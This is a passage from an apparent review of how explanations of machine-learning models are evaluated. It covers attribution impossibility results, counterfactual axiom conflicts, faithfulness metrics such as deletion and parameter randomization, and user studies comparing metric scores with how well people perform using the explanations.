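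The theorem has consequences for user studies. It assumes a reader who makes the best possible use of the attribution, so a real person with the same information cannot do better in the worst case. But a real person may have more information. A loan officer who knows that the bank requires its score to rise with income can predict the effect of a raise without the table. If loan officers in an experiment predict such effects well, the experimenter has to find out how much of their success comes from the explanation.

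### Correlated features and retrained models

Bilodeau's theorem is about a single model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens when someone trains the model again. They describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since Integrated Gradients has both. Their own result concerns rankings of features by importance, and they want a ranking to have three properties:

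- *Faithful*: if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- *Decisive*: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other. Caraker and colleagues call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with the axiom about sums.

Suppose income and debt are so closely correlated that one training run produces a model in which income has the larger attribution, while another run produces a model in which debt does. A decisive ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it must also put income first for the second model. But a faithful ranking must put debt first for that model, which is a contradiction.

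The proof uses nothing specific to SHAP, so it applies to any method that gives each feature a number. It does not show any fault in the Shapley axioms, which apply to one model at a time and do not require stability.

The proof assumes that two training runs can rank a pair of features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They argue that this is unavoidable if two correlated features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the data statistically unchanged, and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Each feature should then rank first in half of all runs. Correlation alone is not enough. In their simulations, features with unequal effects never changed places, even at a correlation of 0.95. The subtitle's claim that no ranking has all three properties "under collinearity" is therefore broader than what they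 prove.

Caraker and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code contains 305 theorems and lemmas, most of them short, and 16 axioms, which are assumptions about models and training. AI agents wrote most of the code. The checking exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions. In one, the assumptions implied that every collection of models is balanced, meaning that each feature dominates equally often, which is false for a collection of identical models.

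The main theorem needs only the Rashomon property and none of the 16 axioms. The paper's numerical results need further assumptions, and Lean cannot check whether these describe real models. One result concerns gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many small decision trees. It implies that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the trees should use the dominant one 5.3 times as often as the other. In the paper's tests, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

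To see how often rankings change in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of correlated features appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models, and 68% of the datasets were unstable. A single pair of unimportant features was enough to make a dataset unstable, so the survey did not measure changes in the "most important feature", although the introduction describes the result that way. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, and 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

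Models can also rank important features differently. In a breast cancer dataset, measurements of the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and 48% of 50 models ranked the two in the opposite order from the rest. *Signal or noise?* found a similar problem in neural networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but the average correlation between their attributions was only 0.52. The paper contrasts this with the implementation invariance axiom, but that axiom covers only networks that give the same output for every input. Networks with similar accuracy can disagree on many inputs, so each attribution may still be faithful to its own network.

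To make the ranking more stable, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models, computing each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averaging the results across models. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the rate at which pairs of features changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. The low starting rate suggests that many of those features were not truly interchangeable, and averaging helps in such cases because it reveals small but real differences. The averages of truly interchangeable features converge, so the method reports a tie and the ranking no longer orders every pair. Because averages over a finite number of models are never exactly equal, the user needs a statistical test to decide what counts as a tie. Some pairs also need more than 25 models. Perimeter and area, for example, still changed order 30% of the time with averages over 25.

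Averaging also gives up faithfulness to any particular model. That may suit a medical researcher who wants to know which measurements matter in general, or an auditor whose conclusion should not depend on a random seed. But a loan applicant needs an explanation of the particular model that refused the loan. If that model relied on debt, the applicant should hear about debt, even if most other training runs would have relied on income. Caraker and colleagues accept that faithfulness to one model matters when debugging a deployed model, and recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning that their order is unstable.

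### Conflicts among counterfactual axioms

The nine axioms for counterfactual explanations also conflict. Amgoud and Cooper list seven sets of axioms that no explainer can fully satisfy, and show that the only other restrictions come from some axioms implying others. All seven sets include success, which requires the explainer to always return at least one explanation. The table gives the other axioms in each set and the circumstances that cause the conflict, which follow from the definitions.

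| Axioms that conflict with success | When the conflict arises |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, weak validity | Always |
| Non-triviality, feasibility, novelty | Always |
| Non-triviality, coreness | When no single value is common to all inputs with this decision |
| Non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility | In the same circumstances |
| Non-triviality, equivalence, novelty | When every possible value occurs in some input with this decision |
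| Feasibility, sceptical validity | When no set of the input's values always changes the decision if all of them are replaced |
| Novelty, strong validity | When every combination that rules out this decision includes a value the input already has |

The two conflicts that always arise follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, feasibility allows an explanation to contain only values that the applicant already has. Weak validity requires the decision to change, but putting those values into the application leaves it unchanged, so the decision stays the same.

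Novelty and strong validity can also conflict. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with a high income and low debt, and it refuses someone with a high income and high debt. The obvious explanation, "if your debt had been low", satisfies novelty because the applicant does not have low debt. But it violates strong validity, which requires that no one with low debt be refused, because the bank also refuses people with low debt and a low income. The only explanation that satisfies strong validity is "low debt and high income", which violates novelty because the applicant already has a high income. The explainer must therefore violate novelty or strong validity, or return nothing and violate success.

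An explainer that never returns an explanation satisfies eight of the nine axioms, because those eight restrict only the explanations that an explainer does return. This is a good reason not to judge explainers by how many axioms they satisfy.

The conflict does not harm the refused applicant, who does not need a rule that holds for everyone. "If your debt had been low" satisfies weak validity, meaning that the change would reverse this particular decision. An auditor who wants to know which applicants the bank never refuses needs a general rule, and would want "low debt and high income" even though it repeats something true of this applicant. The theorem means that one explanation cannot always meet both needs, so the choice of explanation depends on who will use it.

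## Property checklists and computed metrics

Axioms capture only a few of the properties people want from an explanation. Many others, such as brevity, come in degrees, so researchers list them and look for a way to score each one.

### From twelve properties to seven

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sets out the best-known list, called Co-12 because it has twelve properties whose names begin with "Co". It sorts them by whether they mainly concern the explanation's content (what it conveys about the model), its presentation or its user. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 sources that proposed metrics and arrives at a scheme of seven desiderata, known as VXAI. The table shows where each Co-12 property ended up in VXAI.

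| Group | Co-12 property | What it requires | In VXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model. | Fidelity |
| Content | Coverage | It describes as much of the model's behaviour as possible. | Fidelity |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations. | Consistency |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations. | Continuity |
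| Content | Contrastivity | It shows why this output occurred and not another. | Plausibility |
| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses concepts that people understand. | Parsimony |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short. | Parsimony |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and structure are clear. | Dropped |
| Presentation | Confidence | It indicates how certain the model or the explanation is. | Dropped |
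| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise. | Dropped |
| User | Coherence | It fits what the user already knows and believes. | Plausibility |
| User | Controllability | The user can interact with it or correct it. | Dropped |

Nauta and colleagues call coverage "completeness", which is easy to confuse with the axiom of the same name. VXAI also has two desiderata that Co-12 lacks: efficiency, which includes computing time, and a requirement that the method return an explanation for every input, much like Amgoud and Cooper's success axiom.

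Dembinsky and colleagues dropped context because it depends on the needs of particular users, which no proxy can measure. They dropped controllability partly because the only way they found to measure it required someone to use the explanation. Of the three user properties, only coherence, another name for plausibility, remains. A list restricted to what a computer can score therefore includes nothing about whether an explanation helps the person who receives it.

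The available metrics also cover some properties far more than others. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted them into 41 groups, of which 18 directly measure fidelity and only two measure consistency. Researchers rarely use many metrics at once. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation and 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. In 73 of the papers, researchers scored just one property, often coherence, so a method could count as quantitatively evaluated even if no one had tested whether its explanations were faithful.

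### Deletion and insertion

Most faithfulness metrics alter the input and observe the model's output. The deletion metric replaces features one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest attribution. Let d be the number of features, cₖ the model's score after k replacements, and c_max the highest of these scores. The result is the area under the curve of scores:

Deletion = Σ (cₖ₋₁ + cₖ) / (2 × d × c_max), summed over k = 1, …, d.

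A low number is good, because the score should fall quickly if the explanation has identified the features that support it. Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a high number is good.

Suppose a bank's model awards points for five features and adds them up. An applicant gets 20 points, and a typical applicant gets 10.

| Feature | This applicant | Typical applicant | Difference |
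|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Savings | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Credit history | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Employment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Phone contract | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explanation A credits each feature with all its points, so income ranks first. Explanation B credits each feature with only the points it earned beyond a typical applicant's, so savings rank first and income fourth. Both satisfy completeness, because A's numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and zero, and B's add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the typical score.

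The deletion metric needs a replacement value for each deleted feature. The next table shows the applicant's score after each deletion, first with replacements worth zero points and then with the typical applicant's values.

| Features replaced | A, zeros | B, zeros | A, typical values | B, typical values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
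| 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Deletion score** | **0.30** | **0.42** | **0.71** | **0.65** |

Explanation A scores better when the metric replaces absent features with zeros, and B scores better when it replaces them with typical values. Neither explanation is wrong about the model. The one that shares the metric's baseline scores better, so the comparison mostly reflects the difference in baseline between A and B.

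In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for all linear models. If the replacement is zero, methods that use both a feature's weight and its value, including Integrated Gradients, do best. If the replacement is the original value plus random noise, methods that use the gradient alone do best. They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier with 11 kinds of replacement, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement used. A researcher could therefore choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

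Images have no obvious equivalent of a typical applicant. A black patch looks empty to a person, but Picard and colleagues found that the classifier still confidently predicted some class for most of the fully replaced images. Realistic replacements can fail too. They give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. If a generative model fills in the deleted snow, it will probably draw more snow, so the score will stay high and a faithful map will look unfaithful.

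Insertion gave a much steadier ranking of the methods, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. The steadiness may not be a reason to prefer insertion, because it may only reflect how the classifier reacts to such images, whichever replacement produced them.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that both metrics also use only the order of the attributions, not their size. An explanation that gave income 100 points and the other features 3, 2, 1 and 0 would get the same deletion score as A, though it would give the applicant a very different impression.

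### Remove and retrain

One answer to the problem of strange inputs is to make them normal for the model. In remove-and-retrain, researchers delete the most important features, according to the explanation, from the whole dataset and train a new model on what is left. The measure is the loss of accuracy:

Loss = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model.

A large loss suggests that the explanation found features that mattered. But Nauta and colleagues object that the procedure no longer tests whether the explanation is faithful to the original model. A faithful explanation of the earlier model, which outputs x₁ and ignores its copy x₂, names x₁. If researchers delete x₁ and retrain, the new model will use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the faithful explanation will appear worthless. Remove-and-retrain measures whether the data contain a substitute for the feature, which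 might be useful to someone deciding which medical tests to stop paying for.

### Localization, stability and sparsity

Localization metrics compare a saliency map with a region that someone has marked, such as a box around the dog in a photograph. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel is inside the region, and the result over many images is hits / (hits + misses). Intersection over union compares the set A of pixels above some brightness with the marked region B:

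IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If A has 40 pixels, B has 60 and they share 30, the score is 30/70, or about 0.43.

The most common kind of metric in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a dataset of supposedly correct ones. Some of these datasets are synthetic, but where people supplied the correct answers, the score tends to measure plausibility. For example, a map that correctly showed the husky classifier's reliance on snow would score poorly against a box drawn around the dog. Always highlighting the centre of the picture could score well, because the subject is often there.

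Stability metrics measure how much an explanation φ changes when the input changes slightly. Maximum sensitivity takes the worst case within a small distance r:

Maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

In practice, researchers test a sample of nearby inputs. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 20 altered copies of each input and also reported the average change. A low value does not guarantee a good explanation, since a bank that sent every applicant the same table would get a perfect score of zero. A high value can also be right if the model's output changes sharply between nearby inputs. Nauta and colleagues therefore cite advice to check that the output has stayed the same before comparing the explanations.

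Sparsity metrics measure how concentrated an explanation is. Gomez and colleagues rescale a saliency map to run from 0 to 1 and divide its maximum by its mean. Pereira and colleagues use entropy instead. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, then

Complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is 0 when one feature has all the credit and ln d when all d features share it equally. Explanations A and B from the five-feature example both have a sparsity of 2 and a complexity of 1.28, even though they rank the features differently, because their shares are the same four tenths, three tenths, two tenths and one tenth. Neither formula refers to the model, so an explanation could name one feature at random and get the best possible complexity score.

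### The parameter-randomization check

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs neither replacement values nor marked regions. A network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, encode everything it has learned, so an explanation that reflects this learning should change when someone replaces the parameters with random numbers. In the paper's smallest example, the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the parameters change.

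For a deep network, the tester computes a saliency map, randomizes the layer nearest the output, computes the map again and measures how similar the two maps are, for example by correlating their pixel rankings. The tester then continues layer by layer until the whole network is random. In a second version, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained.

Picard and colleagues recount that some methods failed the check because their maps depended only on the input image. People had not noticed this by looking, because the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in any picture. Given a photograph of a bird, a viewer expects a good classifier to use roughly the bird's outline, so the map would look right whether the classifier used the bird's shape, the branch behind it or nothing at all. The formal test found a fault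 that visual inspection could not have, since the maps contained no sign of it.

Nauta and colleagues describe passing the parameter randomization check as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A method that used the parameters only to generate random noise would pass easily. Researchers sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to its own image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the model in some way.

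### How far the metrics agree

Metrics that all measure faithfulness should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. An early large comparison, the M4 benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues (2023), scored attribution methods for faithfulness across several metrics, models and kinds of data. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of averaging scores from different metrics because an average conceals disagreement, and they cite M4 as an example.

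Klein and colleagues examined the disagreement directly with their own benchmark, LATEC. It covers 17 methods for making saliency maps and 20 metrics, and varies the model, the dataset and the kind of data, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Each metric ranked the methods. For each method, the team then tested whether its ranks varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks would.

For images, they ran this test on three datasets with three models each. The complexity metrics always agreed better than chance, while the faithfulness metrics did in 44% of cases on average and the stability metrics in 40%. The results depended heavily on the explanation method. The faithfulness metrics agreed in all nine cases for Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that was the best method overall, but in none for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the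 output changes. These percentages are rough, because a test on about ten ranks can easily miss moderate agreement, and the threshold was loose enough to find agreement in one random case out of ten.

More recent tests show similarly mixed results. *DocXEval* (2026) compared nine faithfulness metrics on models that read documents. Five correlated strongly with one another, a sixth correlated moderately, and two showed no correlation with the rest. Some of this agreement was predictable, because two of the five calculate areas from the same kind of deletion curve. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either measures faithfulness.

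Even for a single network, the best explanation method can be different for each metric. Gomez and colleagues scored six saliency-map methods on a network that identifies bird species. Grad-CAM++ had the best deletion score, Score-CAM the best insertion score and Ablation CAM the highest sparsity. RISE came first on a new metric, the correlation between each area's saliency and the drop in the model's score when that area is removed.

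Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested explanations more directly by shifting one feature at a time by a fixed amount and checking whether the features with the largest attributions changed the prediction most. For models of house prices, the rank correlation between attribution and change in prediction was 0.63 with SHAP and 0.71 with LIME. For models of wine quality, it was about 0.3 with both. Between 26% and 33% of the features that the explanations marked as irrelevant still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation.

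Part of this mismatch is expected. In a linear model, when SHAP draws features independently, a feature whose value is exactly average has an attribution of zero, however large its coefficient, but shifting that feature still changes the prediction. The test would then record a failure even though SHAP correctly computed the feature's contribution relative to the average. Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation does not necessarily mean the explanation method has failed.

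### Bad measurements and different properties

Metrics can disagree because one of them measures badly or because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that most disputes about faithfulness are of the second kind, because an explanation rarely specifies exactly what it claims about the model.

Take the bank that refuses anyone who has a low income or wants a large loan, and an applicant to whom both apply. The explanation names only income. Let s(x) be the model's score for refusal, which is 1 if it refuses the application and 0 if it does not. Two common metrics are

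Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the named features kept),

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(the named features removed).

A low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score are good. If the tester keeps the low income and replaces the large loan with a small one, the bank still refuses, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result here. If the tester replaces the low income and keeps the large loan, the bank also refuses, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst. Both metrics work correctly, because low income was enough for a refusal but the refusal did not depend on it. The explanation's faithfulness depends on whether the bank meant to tell the applicant that low income was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on it.

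The black patches are meant to test whether the classifier depends on a region, but the score falls partly because the patch is unlike the training data. The property is sensible but poorly measured, and a better replacement for the region could improve the measurement. Picard and colleagues built one by searching for an image that produces almost no activity in the network's last layers. It removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. An improvement of this kind would not settle the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because neither metric is faulty.

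Researchers can look for bad measurements by using models whose workings they already know. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies small, hand-built neural networks and the attributions that a correct method should produce for them. Building the networks by hand avoids a weakness of ordinary tests on synthetic data, where the network may have learned a rule other than the intended one. But someone still has to decide which attributions are correct, and the five-feature example has two defensible answers even though its model is completely transparent.

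### What scores offer that user studies do not

Computed metrics scale better than user studies. Klein and colleagues computed 378,000 scores, whereas Jesus and colleagues collected 1,300 reviews from fraud analysts. Small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, too many to show to people. This makes scores useful during development for discarding bad versions before asking anyone to look at them.

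Scores are also repeatable. Anyone with the same model, data and settings can recompute a deletion score, and Klein and colleagues published all their maps and scores for others to reanalyse. Nauta and colleagues cite complaints that user studies are rarely replicable or even comparable. However, repeatability does not make a score valid, since the five-feature example gives the same answers every time, including the contradictory ones.

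The third advantage is that a well-designed score does not depend on whether the explanation is persuasive. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments that people favour simple explanations close to their own expectations, a preference that penalizes methods that reflect the network more accurately. People shown a strange saliency map also cannot tell whether the map or the model is wrong. The edge-detector case supports this argument, but the argument applies mainly to studies that ask people whether an explanation looks right. A persuasive but inaccurate explanation would be less likely to do well in a study that measured whether people could predict the model's errors. Localization scores based on human annotation lack this advantage, because they reward a map for matching what people expect.

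Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics for explanations come with a threshold for a good score, and suggest comparing explanations with random ones. They also warn that a metric becomes less informative once a method has optimized for it. A program that searches for the smallest change that would get a loan approved will score well on a metric of how small the change is, even if the applicant cannot make that change.

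## Studies that compare metric scores with people's performance

A computed metric is most valuable if the methods that score well on it also help people. Researchers can check this by computing the metric for a set of explanations and measuring how well people do a task with those same explanations. Some studies compare whole methods to see whether people do best with the highest-scoring one. Others look for a correlation between the scores of individual explanations from a single method and people's accuracy when using them. Nearly all of this work concerns saliency maps.

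### Judging a classifier's labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs, each with the label a classifier had chosen and its confidence in that label. Participants decided whether the label was correct. About half worked with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the rest with photographs of 120 dog breeds.

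One group in each half saw no explanation. Two groups saw common saliency maps. One of these was Grad-CAM, which uses a network's last image-processing layer to draw a smooth, coarse heatmap, and the other was Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. A fourth group saw placebo heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw nearest examples, the three training images with the same label that the network treated as most similar to the photograph.

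| Shown with the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and placebo heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest examples than with Grad-CAM or the placebo, and their performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the examples often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, and lay people could not tell the two apart.

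These averages come from an unusual mix of images. The classifier had labelled a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also recalculated the results without the altered images, weighting correct and incorrect labels by how often each occurs in the full datasets, where most labels are right. Nearest examples then gave the best result on dog breeds, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted every label above a set confidence. On ImageNet, all three kinds of heatmap, including the placebo, beat such a program by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Most people who saw explanations accepted more labels, which helps when the labels are usually right. So the ranking of explanations depended on how often the classifier was wrong, even with the same task and participants.

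The metrics in this study were localization scores, based on boxes people had drawn around the objects. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between an image's score and people's accuracy was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of intersection over union. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

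This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations only on correctly labelled images, because the boxes mark the true object. The right answer for these images is always "yes", so accuracy here is just how often people accepted the label, and the result cannot show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch mistakes. The numbers of participants and images also imply that only about two people judged each image with each explanation. Accuracy on a single image was therefore usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and that much noise would hide all but a strong relation.

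*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result with a different task. In 19 experiments with 50 people each, participants either rated their confidence in one prediction after seeing its explanation or picked the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation. Most of the experiments hid the category names so that people had to rely on the explanations. With Grad-CAM and photographs of birds, participants picked the correct prediction 71% of the time when the classifier had been right and 26% of the time when it had been wrong; guessing would give 25%. Localization scores barely correlated with people's confidence and had no clear relation to their choices.

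Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest examples were right in 138 of 180 cases (77%), and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right in 102 of 150 (68%). Nguyen and colleagues describe the examples as significantly more useful to experts, but the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, even if every answer counts as independent. The experts were no more accurate with Grad-CAM than the lay participants had been.

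### Recognising what is left of an input

Researchers can also test people and a model on the same task. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, masked photographs of faces so that only the pixels an explanation method ranked highest were visible. The visible share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60% of the image. At each step, 62 crowd workers labelled the face as happy or angry, or answered "I don't know". The computed metric was the classifier's performance on the same masked faces.

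The experiment compared the plain gradient with two other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that keeps only positive signals and tends to produce sharp outlines. People were most accurate with Guided Backpropagation and least accurate with the plain gradient, and the gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. There was no clear ranking of the methods by the classifier's performance, and the plain gradient came first at some mask sizes.

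*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), an earlier and longer account of the study, reports that the classifier correctly labelled 59% of the 114 happy and angry faces when shown them whole. Always answering "happy" would have scored 61%, since 69 of the faces were happy. A classifier this poor on whole faces could hardly show which masks preserved the important parts, so the lack of a ranking is little evidence against the metric.

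The human ranking also needs careful interpretation. People can recognise a smile without knowing anything about the classifier, so their accuracy measures how recognisable the remaining pixels are, and outlines help keep a face recognisable. Guided Backpropagation also failed the parameter-randomization check. A method can therefore rank first with people in this test while conveying little about the model.

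Participants using Guided Backpropagation also more often gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, which Biessmann and Refiano interpret as a harmful side effect of intuitive explanations. But participants never saw the classifier's answer, and when few pixels were visible, they chose "I don't know" much less often with Guided Backpropagation than with the plain gradient. People who answer more often will sometimes make the same mistake as the classifier by chance.

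Müller, Thoß and colleagues used a similar design in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* and found more agreement. People and a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, classified photographs from the segments that an explanation method had selected. Grad-CAM's segments were easy for both to classify when the photographs showed indoor scenes or landscapes, but not when they showed objects. The reverse was true for XRAI, a method that highlights connected regions. This agreement did not hold for segments that other people had selected, so a model's performance on partial images is not a general substitute for human performance. Still, the result suggests that Biessmann and Refiano might have found a closer match with a better classifier.

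Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on text in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*. They showed crowd workers between 5 and 40 words from a film review or news item, replaced the rest with dots and asked for the category. An explanation method had ranked these words highest for BERT, a language model from 2018. In the main experiment, 400 people judged texts that BERT had classified correctly. The table gives the results for film reviews, with people's accuracy weighted to count more when few words were visible. The comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better, come from earlier published work on the same kind of model and reviews.

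| Method | People's accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82% | 0.17 |
| Plain gradient | 80% | 0.11 |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 79% | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 54% | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 52% | 0.06 |
| Random words | 43% | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.32 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, but people performed worst with its explanations. Lu and colleagues conclude that good metric scores do not guarantee good human results, but the disagreement comes almost entirely from LIME. The rank correlation between human performance and comprehensiveness is about 0.1 for all seven rows and about 0.8 without LIME. People did no better with LIME's words than with random ones, perhaps because the default settings Lu and colleagues used suited it badly. The published comprehensiveness score came from a different run of LIME, so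 the explanations it measured may differ in quality from those people saw.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did well because it satisfies the axioms of sensitivity and implementation invariance. Their results give little support to this explanation, because on film reviews people were almost as accurate with the plain gradient, which violates sensitivity, as with Integrated Gradients.

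### Learning to predict a classifier

In the experiments described so far, people could see the explanation when they answered, but *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) removed it before testing them. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each. They then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without maps. They did this three times, studying 15 images in total. An explanation could help only if it taught people something about the classifier that applied to new images.

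Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three datasets, after removing those who failed checks on attention and understanding. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. One group saw no maps, and another saw placebo maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier.

The measure of success is called Utility. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for a new image x. After participants have studied K examples,

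Utility-K = P(a person who studied explanations predicts f(x)) / P(a person who studied none predicts f(x)).

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of Utility-K as K grows, scaled so that 1 still means no gain. With three test sessions, the overall Utility is close to the average of three ratios. In the husky experiment, for example, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of outputs in the three sessions, while people without maps correctly predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, so Grad-CAM's Utility is 1.34.

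The three datasets represent different reasons for wanting an explanation. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and people had to discover this bias. Half of the predictions they saw were wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart did not help. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families by details that most people would not notice, such as veins and edges. The third tested whether people could understand a classifier's failures. It used two kinds of fox from ImageNet that the classifier often confused, and half of the predictions were again wrong. An asterisk marks a significant gain over no explanation.

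| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, was the only method that helped significantly on two datasets. No method helped on foxes.

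Utility is a ratio, so its values are not comparable between datasets. People without explanations correctly predicted about 75% of the outputs for leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only about 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM achieved on huskies. This limit partly explains the lower Utility values for leaves.

Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with faithfulness, measured as one minus the deletion score. The relation was weak and possibly negative. Some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves were among the most faithful by this measure. Two other faithfulness metrics, insertion and μFidelity, predicted Utility no better. Faithfulness scores on foxes were not unusually low, so poor faithfulness did not explain the failure there.

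Six methods are too few to establish a negative relation or to rule out a moderate positive one, because a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The fox data add almost nothing, since there were no real differences in usefulness for a metric to predict. Still, the finding is evidence against the claim that deletion scores reliably identify the most useful map. Researchers often use the scores for that purpose when they introduce a new method.

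Another computed score matched people's performance better. Colin and colleagues extracted the regions that each method highlighted for the two classes and used a model of human visual perception to calculate how similar they looked. Utility tended to be lower when the regions looked more alike, and all six methods had high similarity scores on foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that above some level of similarity, knowing where to look is no longer enough. But Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.41 on leaves, as high as any on foxes, and still helped people significantly. The score may be more useful for identifying hard pairs of classes than for choosing between methods.

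### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

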